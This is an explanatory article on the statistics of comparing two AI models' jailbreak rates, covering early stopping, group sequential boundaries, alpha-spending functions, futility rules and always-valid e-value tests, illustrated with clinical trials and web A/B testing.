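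Stopping because the money has run out doesn't raise the false-positive rate, provided the timing is unrelated to the results. Suppose an evaluator plans to run 500 prompts, but her access to the models expires after 437 and she tests once on what she has. Johari and colleagues point out that the ordinary test keeps its false-positive rate at alpha for every fixed sample size. If alpha is 5%, the rate is 5% at both 437 and 500 prompts, so it still averages 5% when something unrelated to the results determines the number. Stopping early only reduces the test's power.

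This only works if the budget is unrelated to the results. A manager who pays for another batch because the gap looks promising violates that condition. So does an evaluator who would have stopped at 200 prompts if B had been clearly ahead, even if she actually runs out of money at 437. A budget set in tokens is a borderline case. Models usually write more when they comply than when they refuse, so the tokens run out sooner when jailbreaks are frequent. But if both models draw on one budget and receive prompts in turn, the stopping point depends on their combined token use and not on which of them is ahead, so it should have little effect on false wins.

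Stopping once an estimate is precise enough, as AISI's optstop tool does, is also risky, because a lucky run with no jailbreaks can make a model look both safe and precisely measured. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that the tool guards against this by multiplying the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop when the estimated rate is below 1%. This makes it collect more data where rare events matter most.

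### The winner's lead looks too large

Spotify warns that early stopping exaggerates the winner's lead, and this happens even when one model really is better. With rates near 10%, a gap has to be at least 8.3 points to be significant after 100 prompts per model. The minimum is 5.9 points after 200, 4.8 after 300, 4.2 after 400 and 3.7 after 500. If B's true lead is 4 points, any result that lets an evaluator declare B the winner before the 500-prompt check overstates that lead.

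When the true lead is 4 points and B wins at the first look, the observed lead averages about 10.5 points, more than two and a half times the true lead. A company that published this figure would correctly report that its new model was safer but greatly overstate the improvement.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, call this exaggeration the winner's curse when it arises in a test with low power. They discuss a published claim that rounding the corners of square buttons on a web page raised the share of visitors who clicked by 55%, with a p-value of 0.037, and report that tests with much higher power found little or no effect. *SNOOP* (2006), which presents a teaching program that simulates researchers who peek, notes that peeking produces more false positives when there is no effect and inflates estimates when there is one.

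Stricter thresholds for early looks control false wins, but they make a test that stops at any given look overestimate B's lead by more, because the observed lead must be larger to pass. An evaluator who stops early and wants to report how much safer B is needs either an estimate that accounts for the stopping rule or a new sample.

### How often people do this

The most direct evidence comes from companies testing web pages. In 2014, customers of the testing platform Optimizely could check their results every day, and by default the platform labelled a page a "winner" when its confidence score reached 95%. It applied a matching threshold for losers, so the rule was equivalent to a two-sided test at the 10% level. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) used daily records of 2,101 of these experiments to compare those just above the threshold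 with those just below it. If customers had ignored the threshold, they should have ended experiments in both groups at about the same rate.

Berman and colleagues estimate that 57% of experimenters with results near the threshold stopped because they had reached it. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), another version of the paper, puts the figure at 73% for positive effects. Among these experiments, early stopping raised the share of declared effects that were not real from 33% to 42% in one version and to 40% in the other. This share differs from the risk of a false win. It was already high because roughly three-quarters of the page changes made no difference, so there were few true effects to find.

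Miller and Hosanagar (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, which examined 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform. (This is Alex Miller, not the Miller who wrote *How Not To Run an A/B Test*.) If people stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, final p-values should cluster just under 0.05, but they found essentially no clustering at any of the usual thresholds. This was despite a dashboard that encouraged people to stop at significance. According to an earlier version of the paper, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), the dashboard changed a result's colour and moved it from "pending" to "actionable" when it became significant.

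Berman and colleagues had better data for this question, because daily records show what an experimenter had just seen when she stopped. Final p-values are less informative. On a busy website, one more day of traffic can move a p-value well past 0.05, which would make any cluster near that threshold harder to see. But Miller and Hosanagar's simulations suggest that they would have detected even a modest amount of early stopping, so the two groups of customers may have behaved differently. Miller and Hosanagar suggest that firms have an economic reason to avoid fooling themselves and may learn from experience. Berman and colleagues note that an agency paid to show that its own campaign worked has less reason to be careful.

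Turner and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to "adding data until the results look good". The survey measured how many had ever done this, not how often. Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials in the 1970s. In 34 trials they had specified the number of patients in advance, but in 33 they analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none, so they were free to decide during the trial when to stop.

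I found no comparable count for safety evaluators. Pilditch writes that evaluations of language models often use fixed budgets, with the same number of attempts at every item, which would give evaluators fewer chances to stop while one model is ahead. Extending a test that narrowly missed significance seems more likely, particularly when a company is testing its own model and can easily write more prompts.

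Early stopping may also become more common as evaluations get more expensive. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on making evaluations cheaper, including methods that stop once a comparison between two models looks settled. They warn that stopping early is reliable only with a valid sequential rule. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks evaluators to report how they selected their requests and how much the results vary across repeated complete runs. Without that information, it advises treating differences between jailbreak rates as only descriptive. It would help if evaluators also reported how many times they looked at the results, since a reader who sees a total of 500 requests often cannot tell whether the evaluator planned 500 or stopped there because B had just pulled ahead.

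## Planning the looks in advance

Evaluators tend to send prompts in batches of a few hundred, then wait for the responses and for a judge to mark them. Pocock described similar conditions in cancer trials. Results reached the statistician late, nobody had time to watch them constantly, and the organisers met two or three times a year. He considered it unethical and inefficient to wait for the last patient before drawing any conclusion, but he knew of no cancer trial that had successfully used a formal test after every patient. In *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977), he proposed the group sequential test as a compromise, in which statisticians analyse the results only after each of a few planned batches.

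### How many looks are worth having

Pocock calculated how many patients such a trial needs for a 90% chance of detecting a given difference, with an overall alpha of 5%. The table below gives his figures as percentages of the sample a single test would need. The averages apply if the true difference is as large as the organisers planned for.

| Planned looks | Average sample | Largest possible sample |
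|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 78% | 110% |
| 3 | 72% | 115% |
| 5 | 69% | 121% |
| 10 | 67% | 127% |
| 20 | 67% | 133% |

A single interim look reduces the average sample size by 22%, and going from five looks to 20 reduces it by only another two percentage points. In one of Pocock's examples, testing after every pair of patients requires 116.6 patients on average, slightly more than the 115.2 required with five looks. People who favour planned looks see this as the main reason not to check after every prompt.

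The savings disappear when the two models are equally safe, because the evaluator then usually continues to the last look. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports that Pocock's design with three looks needs 28% fewer observations on average than a single test when the planned difference is real, but 14% more when there is no difference. Ling and colleagues add that testing in stages can take longer even when it uses fewer prompts, because each batch has to wait for the one before it.

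### Pocock's constant threshold

In the running example, five looks at the usual threshold of 1.96 raised the risk of a false win to about 14%. Pocock's rule uses the same higher threshold at every look, chosen so that the total risk over all the looks is 5%. For five looks, z must exceed 2.41, which means a p-value below 0.0158. The p-value must be below 0.0294 for two looks and below 0.0106 for ten. As a simple version, Pocock suggests that trial organisers plan no more than ten looks and stop if p is below 0.01.

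These levels are less strict than 5% divided by the number of looks (0.01 for five looks), because the looks share data and some false wins appear at more than one of them.

Under Pocock's rule with five looks, an evaluator who reaches 500 prompts without an earlier significant result still needs a z-statistic above 2.41, compared with 1.96 for a single test. If the true jailbreak rates were 12% and 8%, using this rule would lower her power at 500 prompts from about 56% to about 46%.

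### O'Brien and Fleming's falling threshold

O’Brien and Fleming, in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979), set a very high threshold at the first look and lower it as the data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the threshold at look k is

2.04 × √(5/k),

which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The last of these is close to 1.96, so the early looks cost very little. O'Brien and Fleming report virtually the same power as for a single test, and in the running example it falls only from about 56% to 55%.

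With rates near 10%, the rule lets the evaluator declare B the winner at any of the five looks if B has had at least 20 fewer jailbreaks than A. After 100 prompts, a gap of 20 would mean something like 20 jailbreaks against none, which almost never happens. After 500, it could be 60 against 40. Under Pocock's rule, the required gap is 11 jailbreaks at the first look, then 15, 18, 21 and 23.

O'Brien and Fleming's rule therefore seldom stops a test very early. *Sequential monitoring of clinical trials*, a computing exercise, gives the probability of stopping by each look for designs with 90% power. Pocock's rule detects the planned difference by the second of five looks 47% of the time, while O'Brien and Fleming's does so 13% of the time. By the fourth look, the figures are 81% and 75%.

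### Two valid rules, two answers

Applied to the running example, the rules disagree.

| Prompts per model | B's lead in jailbreaks | z | Pocock's threshold | O'Brien and Fleming's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.67 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 300 | 13 | 1.76 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.89 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 500 | 20 | 2.11 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

z never crosses Pocock's threshold, and it only just crosses O'Brien and Fleming's, at 500 prompts. If B had been jailbroken 41 times instead of 40, z would have been 1.99, and the evaluator could not have declared a winner under either rule, although she still could have with a single planned test.

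The thresholds are well established. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) lists the same constants to two decimal places, and the software output in *Sequential monitoring of clinical trials* matches them to four decimal places.

Both rules are valid because each limits the total risk of a false win to 5%, but they divide that risk differently among the looks. Suppose that 1,000 evaluators each compare two equally safe models. Under Pocock's rule, about 16 of them would declare a winner at the first look, followed by 12, 9, 7 and 6 at the later ones. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, none would declare a winner at the first look, followed by 1, 8, 17 and 24. Both sets add up to 50, or 5% of the evaluators. O'Brien and Fleming's rule leaves much more of the risk for the final look, so a modest lead at 500 prompts can count as a win, but an evaluator who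 uses it gives up most of her chances of an early win. If the first batch had produced 15 jailbreaks of A and 4 of B, z would have been 2.65, and only Pocock's rule would have let her stop.

She has to choose the rule before she sees any results. If she kept both rules available and reported whichever gave her a winner, her risk of a false win would be about 7%.

The same disagreement arises in a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. Pocock used it as an illustration, supposing that the organisers had planned five looks. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other, which gives z = 2.06 and p = 0.039. Pocock's rule requires p below 0.0158, so he called the difference "interesting but inconclusive". The difference would have been barely significant under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, published the following year.

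The choice of test can matter more than the choice of rule. If both models received the same 500 prompts and the results split as in the earlier paired table, McNemar's test gives z = 2.83 at the last look, which exceeds both thresholds.

According to the James Lind Library, most trial statisticians had come to favour conservative early thresholds like O'Brien and Fleming's by the late 1990s or early 2000s. One reason, given in SAS's software manual *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, is that a trial stopped early by Pocock's rule may have too large a p-value to persuade doctors to adopt the treatment. Jailbreak evaluators have another reason, because they may have only a handful of jailbreaks to count after 100 prompts, and the normal approximation behind all these thresholds is least accurate when counts are small.

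Pocock's rule is more attractive when each run is expensive and the gap might be very wide. If a first batch of 100 independent runs per model had shown the 29% and 6% from AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, z would have been about 4.3. With five planned looks, that is far above Pocock's threshold of 2.41 but below O'Brien and Fleming's first-look threshold of 4.56, so an evaluator using O'Brien and Fleming's rule would have had to run a second batch.

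### Reporting the result

The evaluator who declares B the winner at the fifth look should not report the ordinary p-value of 0.035 as if it came from a single test. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* describes the usual adjustment, which treats a win at an earlier look as stronger evidence than a win at a later one, so the adjusted p-value includes the chance of winning at any earlier look. In the running example, the adjusted p-value is about 0.045 under O'Brien and Fleming's rule.

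The interval widens too. Multiplying the standard error by 2.04 puts B's lead between 0.1 and 7.9 points, compared with 0.3 to 7.7 for a single test. With Pocock's 2.41, the interval runs from B being 0.6 points worse to 8.6 points better.

Stopping a test early because one model is ahead also exaggerates the difference between the models. *Sequential Analysis* recommends reporting two estimates of the difference, one adjusted for early stopping and one unadjusted. The unadjusted estimate is still useful for later combining many studies, because studies that stopped early are small and count for less, and those that ran to the end bring the average back down.

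### Changing the timetable

Both rules, as first published, require the evaluator to fix the number of looks and space them equally. Lan and DeMets point out that trial committees sometimes change how often they meet, and that slow recruitment can prolong a trial. Evaluators face similar problems when an outage delays a batch or a judge takes longer than expected.

Lan and DeMets's solution fixes in advance how quickly the 5% risk may be used up. The evaluator chooses a spending function, which sets how much of the risk she may have used by the time she has collected a fraction t of the planned prompts. It must rise with t and reach 5% when t is 1. At each look, she computes the threshold that uses exactly the risk that has become available since the previous look. This calculation uses only the current and past looks, so she doesn't need to know how many there will be.

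For a two-sided test at 5%, one function that closely imitates Pocock's rule is

0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t),

and one that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's is

4 − 4Φ(2.24/√t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Halfway through the prompts, the first has released 62% of the risk and the second about 6%. With five equal batches, the final thresholds are 2.39 and 2.03, compared with 2.41 and 2.04 for the original rules. Lan and DeMets also consider spending the risk at a constant rate, which gives a final threshold of 2.28. The running example's z of 2.11 would pass only the O'Brien–Fleming version.

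Suppose the evaluator uses the Pocock version with a maximum of 500 prompts per model, and an outage delays her first look from 100 prompts to 130. The threshold would have been 2.44 at 100 prompts, but it is 2.36 at 130 because more of the risk is available by then. Later thresholds adjust to compensate.

She can also add a look, but this raises the threshold she must meet later. *Sequential monitoring of clinical trials* gives the example of a study that spends its risk at a constant rate, with looks planned at 20%, 50% and 100% of the data. Adding a look at 75% raises the final threshold from 2.14 to 2.24.

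According to *Sequential Analysis*, this flexibility requires that the decision to look not depend on the results so far. An evaluator can safely add a look because a committee has moved its meeting. But if she adds one because B has just pulled ahead, her risk of a false win can exceed 5% even if she recalculates the thresholds.

A researcher also cannot use a spending function to extend a test that narrowly missed significance. If she planned 400 prompts and tested at 400, she has spent her whole 5% alpha, and another 100 prompts cannot give her a valid significant result under that plan. Collecting more data than planned before the final test is less of a problem. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, a study collects 206 observations instead of 198, and the researcher lowers the final p-value threshold from 0.0216 to 0.0208.

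### Keeping the batches comparable

An interim result is useful only if the first batch resembles the later ones. Pilditch lists random order as a critical assumption of early stopping. Many benchmarks group their prompts by subject. If the first 100 prompts all concern weapons and the next 100 concern fraud, a model unusually good at refusing weapons requests may win at the first look and lose its lead later. Shuffling the prompts beforehand prevents this. Pilditch adds that it can also invalidate the decision to stop if evaluators pick prompts in response to earlier results or if a model changes during the evaluation.

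Pocock discusses results that arrive after a trial has stopped. More patients have begun treatment by the time the statistician sees a significant difference, and their results may weaken that difference. An evaluator who sends prompts in parallel can avoid this problem by letting each batch finish before running the test.

He also recommends keeping interim results from the people running the trial. Doctors who see little difference between the treatments may lose interest, and those who see one ahead may drop out or interfere with the random allocation. This risk seems small when a program sends a fixed list of prompts, but larger when people write the attacks by hand, because a team that knows which model is behind may try harder to break the other.

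### Stopping when a win is unlikely

The evaluator may want to stop early to declare a winner, or because finding one has become unlikely. Statisticians call the second reason futility. In the clearest case, so few prompts remain that no result could reach significance.

More often, a significant result is still possible but unlikely. The evaluator can then calculate the conditional power, which is the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumed true gap. Suppose each model had been jailbroken 30 times after 300 prompts. Even if B's true rate were 4 points lower, the chance of passing O'Brien and Fleming's threshold at 500 prompts would be about 3%, and most people would stop rather than collect the remaining 400 responses. In the running example, where z is 1.89 after 400 prompts, the conditional power for a 4-point gap is about 56% under O'Brien and Fleming's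 rule and 25% under Pocock's.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed gap. *Sequential Analysis* notes that the gap the evaluator originally hoped for may be too optimistic by then, but the observed gap is usually too uncertain to replace it.

Stopping for futility never produces a false win, since the evaluator doesn't declare a winner. It can make her miss a real difference, because some tests that start poorly would have gone on to find one. She can limit this risk by spreading the permitted chance of a miss across the looks, just as a spending function spreads the chance of a false win. To keep the same power, she then needs a larger maximum sample.

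She also has to decide whether the futility rule is binding. A binding rule requires her to stop, which prevents some later false wins, so she can lower the threshold for a win slightly. If she then ignores the rule, her risk of a false win may exceed 5%. *Sequential Analysis* says that statisticians usually recommend a non-binding rule, which leaves the threshold for a win unchanged and lets her continue.

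Lan and DeMets suggest an asymmetric design for comparing a new drug with a placebo, because nobody needs to prove that the drug is harmful. They would stop such a trial once a positive result became unlikely. Similarly, a developer testing whether its new model is safer than the old one needs strong evidence to advertise an improvement, but can abandon a disappointing model on weaker evidence.

### Stopping when the models are close enough

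To show that the models are equally safe, the evaluator has to stop for equivalence, which means choosing a margin beforehand and stopping only when the whole interval for the gap between their rates lies inside it. Stopping for futility does not show that they are equally safe.

The two kinds of stopping coincide when she designs the test with enough power. *Sequential Analysis* points out that if a test has 95% power to detect a gap of a given size, failing to detect it lets her reject a gap that large with a 5% error rate. The running example has only 56% power, so failing to detect the gap would be weak evidence against a gap that large.

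Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes many prompts when the margin is small. If jailbreak rates are near 10% and the margin is 2 percentage points either way, an ordinary 95% interval for the difference fits inside the margin only with more than 1,700 prompts per model, even when the observed gap is zero. Repeated looks widen the interval, so they require even more prompts.

### IBM's study of 206 models

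In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM (2026) argue that evaluators should replace fixed sample sizes with group sequential tests. They replayed existing results from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that answer questions about images. The leaderboard covers 206 models and 31 data sets, but the experiments seem to have used only the six data sets listed in the appendix, with about 14,400 questions in total. A language model marked the answers, and the overall score was the unweighted average of the data sets' scores. The researchers used Pocock's spending rule, starting with 600 questions and adding 100 at a time.

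Their headline result concerns one model's score at a time. A user who accepts a 95% interval of ±2.5 points can stop after about 20% of the questions. An interval of ±3 points takes about 15%, ±2 points about 30%, and ±1.5 points about half. Another rule stops once extra questions add little precision. It uses 56% of the questions and widens the interval by 0.132 points.

Most of this saving comes from accepting a less precise answer than the whole benchmark would give. A user who wanted an interval of 2.5 points either side could often have estimated the necessary sample beforehand and tested once. The figure also doesn't apply to small safety benchmarks. At a jailbreak rate of 10%, even a single test on all 520 AdvBench prompts gives an interval of about 2.6 points either side, so a sequential test could not reach 2.5 points and stop early.

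The pairwise results are more relevant to deciding which of two models is safer. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models and stopped each comparison when the difference became significant. When the scores were more than 2 points apart, this usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, and about 24% of all pairs never showed a significant difference. Letting the test also stop when two models were within 2 points of each other saved many questions on the closest pairs.

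Sequential testing separated 76% of the pairs and a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%, but the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many questions. Arviv and colleagues present the gap as a weakness of fixed samples, though they acknowledge in a footnote that their fixed-sample method has more power for the same number of questions. A user can tell when the fixed sample has failed to separate a pair, because the test reports no significant difference, yet they say the user cannot see this.

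They tried three more practical tasks:

- Ranking five models from the top 15, with a margin of 2 points, took 60% of the questions. On average, 2.4 of 20 comparisons per run remained unsettled after the full benchmark.
- Checking whether a new model beat an old one by at least 2 points took 63% of the questions, averaged over 100 pairs. This test could also stop when such an improvement looked unlikely.
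- Screening all the models took 30% of the questions when the test discarded any model scoring below 60 and measured the others to within 2 points. Without the cut-off it took 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the 30% reported earlier for the same precision.

Arviv and colleagues did not correct for comparing many pairs of models. If the two models in each of 1,000 pairs were equally good, a 5% test would still find a winner in about 50 pairs, even with a correction for repeated looks. They also report a "beta of 0.9". *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* shows that beta in gsDesign, the software they used, is the chance of missing a real difference, so a beta of 0.9 would mean a power of 10%. They probably meant a power of 90%.

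### Can a user stop for any reason?

Arviv and colleagues write that a user can in principle stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees, but they also assume that the number of looks is fixed in advance. These statements can both be true if the user stops at a planned look and never goes past the last one.

With five planned looks, Pocock's rule produces five intervals, each extending 2.41 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. The probability that all five contain the true gap is about 95%, so the evaluator can stop at any look for any reason, even because she likes the result, and report that look's interval. For example, if her manager cancels the project after 300 prompts per model, she can report the third interval, which runs from B being 10.3 points better to B being 1.6 points worse.

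The guarantee does not cover looks she adds after seeing the results. Suppose she reaches 500 prompts with z at 2.11, misses Pocock's threshold of 2.41, and adds two more batches of 100 with the same threshold. She now has seven looks, and her risk of a false win is about 6%. If she had no planned last look, she would need a threshold that keeps rising, which always-valid tests provide.

The leaderboard in the IBM study had a fixed number of questions, so a test that started at 600 questions and added 100 at a time could have at most 139 looks. The researchers could therefore have calculated the threshold beforehand. A company that can generate new jailbreak prompts whenever it wants has no maximum number of looks unless it sets one.

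## Tests that stay valid after every prompt

With an always-valid test, the evaluator can check the results after every prompt, stop whenever she likes, and resume later if more funding arrives. Her risk of falsely declaring a winner never exceeds alpha, and she doesn't have to plan the checks or report them.

An always-valid test keeps its guarantee even when nobody knows the stopping rule. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) describes a researcher who collects a second sample because the first gave a promising p-value of 0.02, but who may not know whether she would also have continued at 0.04.

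The idea behind these tests is much older than the terms "e-value" and "e-process", which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) describes as only about five years old. The French mathematician Jean Ville published the central inequality in 1939. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, it divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another, and it stops once the ratio is high or low enough. Herbert Robbins and his collaborators extended Wald's method in the 1960s and 1970s to effects of unknown size and to samples with no upper limit. Johari and colleagues later used this work to produce p-values that a web company's dashboard could display, and a commercial testing platform adopted their method in January 2015.

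### A bet against the null hypothesis

An e-value is the payout from a $1 ticket that bets against the null hypothesis. The payout depends on how the two models respond, and it is set so that its average is at most $1 if the null is true. The buyer therefore can't expect to make money if the null is true, so if she turns $1 into $20, she has reason to doubt the null.

After each payout the evaluator stakes everything she has on the next ticket. If the first ticket pays $1.20 and the second pays 90 cents per dollar, she has $1.08. Her running total is the product of all the payouts so far, and this product is an e-process. Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large. If E is the running total after n tickets and the null hypothesis is true,

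P(E ≥ 1/α after at least one n) ≤ α.

For an alpha of 5% the threshold is 20, and for 1% it is 100.

A casino example shows why. Suppose the evaluator starts with $1, makes only fair or unfavourable bets, and goes home as soon as she has $20. No rule for when to go home can raise her average result above $1. If she reached $20 in more than 5% of her visits, those visits alone would bring her average above $1, so she must reach it in at most 5% of them.

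The inequality covers the whole sequence of tests at once. If 1,000 evaluators compared equally safe models and tested after every prompt forever, all of them would eventually see z pass 1.96, but at most about 50 would ever see E reach 20. If an evaluator keeps testing after E reaches 20, she can still reject the null hypothesis when E later falls to 12.

Ramdas and Wang go further and claim that only methods based on e-processes are "admissible" for this kind of testing, meaning that an evaluator using any other always-valid method could do at least as well with an e-process. That is a good reason to use one if she needs to be able to stop at any time. An evaluator who will look at the results only five times can use a less demanding test.

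### One prompt for each model

A single response from one model gives no evidence about whether two models differ, because the null hypothesis is that their rates are equal, whatever the shared rate is. This was a problem for *Safe Testing*, whose e-values for two-by-two tables applied to a whole batch of results. Grünwald and colleagues saw no easy way to let a researcher stop partway through. Turner and colleagues solved the problem by computing an e-value for each small block of data, which can be as small as one result from each model.

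Before testing starts, the evaluator chooses a jailbreak rate to bet on for each model, here 12% for A and 8% for B. For each response, she divides its probability under her bet by its probability under the midpoint rate of 10%.

| Response | Probability under her bet | Probability at 10% | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbroken | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.200 |
| A not jailbroken | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.978 |
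| B jailbroken | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.800 |
| B not jailbroken | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.022 |

She then multiplies A's number by B's. Her capital grows by 23% if only A complies and shrinks by 22% if only B does. Usually neither complies, and her capital barely changes.

To show that this is a valid e-value, suppose that both models have the same true rate θ. A's average multiplier is

1.2θ + (0.88/0.90)(1 − θ) = 1 + x, where x = (2θ − 0.2)/9.

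The same calculation for B gives 1 − x. If the two responses are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

(1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x².

This never exceeds 1. It is exactly 1 when θ is 10% and 0.992 when θ is 50%. The evaluator doesn't need to know θ, because the bet is fair or unfavourable to her at every value.

The argument works for any two rates she picks, as long as she divides by their midpoint. A's average and B's average are positive and always add up to 2, so their product is at most 1. The argument doesn't use a normal approximation, so the guarantee is exact even with very few jailbreaks.

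The same bet also tests the broader null hypothesis that A is no more vulnerable than B. Write x_A and x_B for the values of x at the two true rates. If A's rate is the same as B's or lower, then x_A is at most x_B, so

(1 + x_A)(1 − x_B) ≤ (1 + x_B)(1 − x_B) ≤ 1.

If E reaches 20, the evaluator can therefore say that B is safer, and not merely that the models differ.

She can stop after any complete pair of results. If 430 results have arrived for A and 412 for B, she counts 412 pairs and sets aside A's other 18 results until the matching results for B arrive. Turner and colleagues also allow unequal blocks, such as two prompts for A and three for B. She can change the block size during the test if she sets it before each block begins.

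### The running example falls short

With the bets set at 12% and 8% in advance, the running example gives these results.

| Prompts per model | Jailbreaks, model A | Jailbreaks, model B | E | 1/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 25 | 15 | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 37 | 24 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 48 | 32 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 60 | 40 | 9.4 | 0.11 |

E never reaches 20, so the evaluator cannot declare B the winner. The last column gives a valid but conservative p-value. At 500 prompts it is 0.11, while the ordinary one-sided p-value is about 0.018. Grünwald and colleagues warn that an e-value will usually look like weaker evidence than a p-value from the same data.

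Even this comparison makes the always-valid test look better than it should, because the bet is one-sided. An evaluator who wants to detect a higher rate in either model could split her dollar, betting 50 cents that A has the higher rate and 50 cents that B does. The test stays valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value. By 500 prompts, the half bet on B would be almost worthless, leaving her with an e-value of about 4.7.

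She does have an option that the other tests deny her, which is to keep going. If the observed rates stayed at 12% and 8%, E would pass 20 after about 670 prompts per model. The extra 170 prompts would need no justification and no correction. (The calculation treats each prompt as a fresh draw, so a fixed benchmark that she works through without replacement needs different treatment.)

### The bets have to come first

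The bets of 12% and 8% happen to match the final observed rates exactly. Turner and colleagues prove that betting on the true rates makes the logarithm of E grow faster on average than that of any other e-value. Therefore, no other fixed pair of rates could have produced an E above 9.4 from these totals with the same method.

If the evaluator had bet on a worse guess, such as 15% and 5%, her dollar would have shrunk to about 3 cents by 500 prompts, even though B was ahead throughout. A bad bet reduces the test's power but never raises her risk of a false win, so she can base her bet on a hunch, a colleague's opinion or an older model's results.

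She cannot choose the rates after seeing the results. With hindsight, she could always name two equal rates, which leave E at exactly 1, so she would never finish below 1 and would often finish above it. Her average under the null hypothesis would then exceed 1, so a value of 9.4 reached this way would not be an e-value, and Ville's inequality would not apply.

She can, however, learn from earlier results, because each bet only has to be in place before the responses it applies to. Turner and colleagues suggest a default for people with no good guess. Before each new pair, the bet for each model is

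(jailbreaks so far + 0.18)/(prompts so far + 0.36).

Both bets start at 50%, so the first pair leaves E unchanged. They then move towards the observed rates. Turner and colleagues chose 0.18 because, in simulations, it came closest to matching an evaluator who knew the true rates. The test would be equally valid with any other positive number.

Evidence builds more slowly when the evaluator has to learn the rates during the test. Suppose she makes no bet on the first 100 prompts and then, before each later batch, bets on the rates observed so far, which are 13% and 7% for the second batch and 12.5% and 7.5% for the third. E reaches only about 3.0 by 500 prompts. Most of the difference between 3.0 and 9.4 comes from the first batch, when she had no data to base a bet on. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor usually knows the old model's rate quite well, and would lose evidence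 by ignoring it.

### Betting on the prompts where the models differ

If both models receive the same prompts, their responses are not independent. The two-proportion bet stays valid when the models tend to fail together, because the multipliers for a jailbreak of A and a jailbreak of B then offset each other more often, which pushes the average combined multiplier further below 1. A benchmark that mixes attacks tuned to each model could push that average above 1 and make the bet invalid.

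A paired e-process avoids this problem and makes better use of the data. Like McNemar's test, it ignores the prompts on which the models agree and, under the null hypothesis, treats the others as coin tosses. An evaluator who puts 70% of her capital on A and 30% on B at even odds multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 when only A is jailbroken and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 when only B is. The average is

0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.

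If A is safer than B, outcomes that go against only A are less common and the average is below 1, so this bet also tests the null hypothesis that A is no more vulnerable than B.

In the paired version of the running example, 35 prompts jailbreak only A and 15 jailbreak only B. Therefore

E = 1.4³⁵ × 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 61.

That is well above 20, so the evaluator can declare B safer using an always-valid test. The same totals gave 9.4 without pairing.

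The improvement comes from testing both models on the same prompts. Wald's earlier test for two separate groups matches results into pairs and ignores pairs with equal outcomes. Turner and colleagues report that, for independent groups, this test does slightly worse than their own e-value when the true difference is small and much worse when it is large. If A's and B's weaknesses were unrelated, the models would differ on about 90 of the 500 prompts, split roughly 55 to 35, and even the best fixed bet would reach an e-value of only about 9. In the example, they differ on only 50 prompts, and the split is much less even.

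The 61 depends on another lucky guess, though, because 35 out of 50 is exactly the 70% that the bet assumed. These are the results for other bets on the same 50 prompts.

| Share bet on A-only outcomes | E after 50 differing prompts |
|---|---|
| 60% | 21 |
| 70% | 61 |
| 80% | 15 |
| 90% | 0.03 |

A bet of 60% just passes, while a bet of 80% fails. The evaluator could instead start at 50% and update after each differing prompt, betting (A-only outcomes so far + 1)/(differing prompts so far + 2) on A. She would then finish with 9.8, which isn't enough. If she only wanted to test whether B was safer, she could spread her starting dollar evenly over every share from 50% to 100%, but she would finish with about 19.6 and narrowly miss. The paired result is strong evidence, but whether it passes depends on the betting rule she wrote down before she began.

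### Stopping for harm, and adding data later

SWEPIS was a Swedish trial of when to induce labour. When its organisers stopped it early, they had seen six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the group induced after 42 weeks and none among 1,381 in the group induced at 41 weeks. Turner and colleagues asked what an e-process would have indicated. They didn't have the order of the births, so they simulated 1,000 possible orders, each ending with the sixth stillbirth.

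They tried several kinds of bet. The most specific used a stillbirth rate of 0.01% in the earlier group and a difference of 0.318 percentage points between the groups, both chosen with the help of a large review of other studies. With these rates, each stillbirth in the later group multiplies E by about 1.94, and uneventful births hardly change it, so the fifth stillbirth takes E past 20. In all 1,000 simulations, the trial would have stopped before the sixth stillbirth.

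Turner and colleagues chose these bets after the trial had ended, so the result shows what an analyst who had chosen them beforehand could have done, but it is not a valid test of the trial itself. When jailbreaks are rare in both models, each one can do little more than double E, because the divisor is the midpoint of the two bets. An evaluator therefore needs at least five jailbreaks to declare a winner, even if they all come from the same model.

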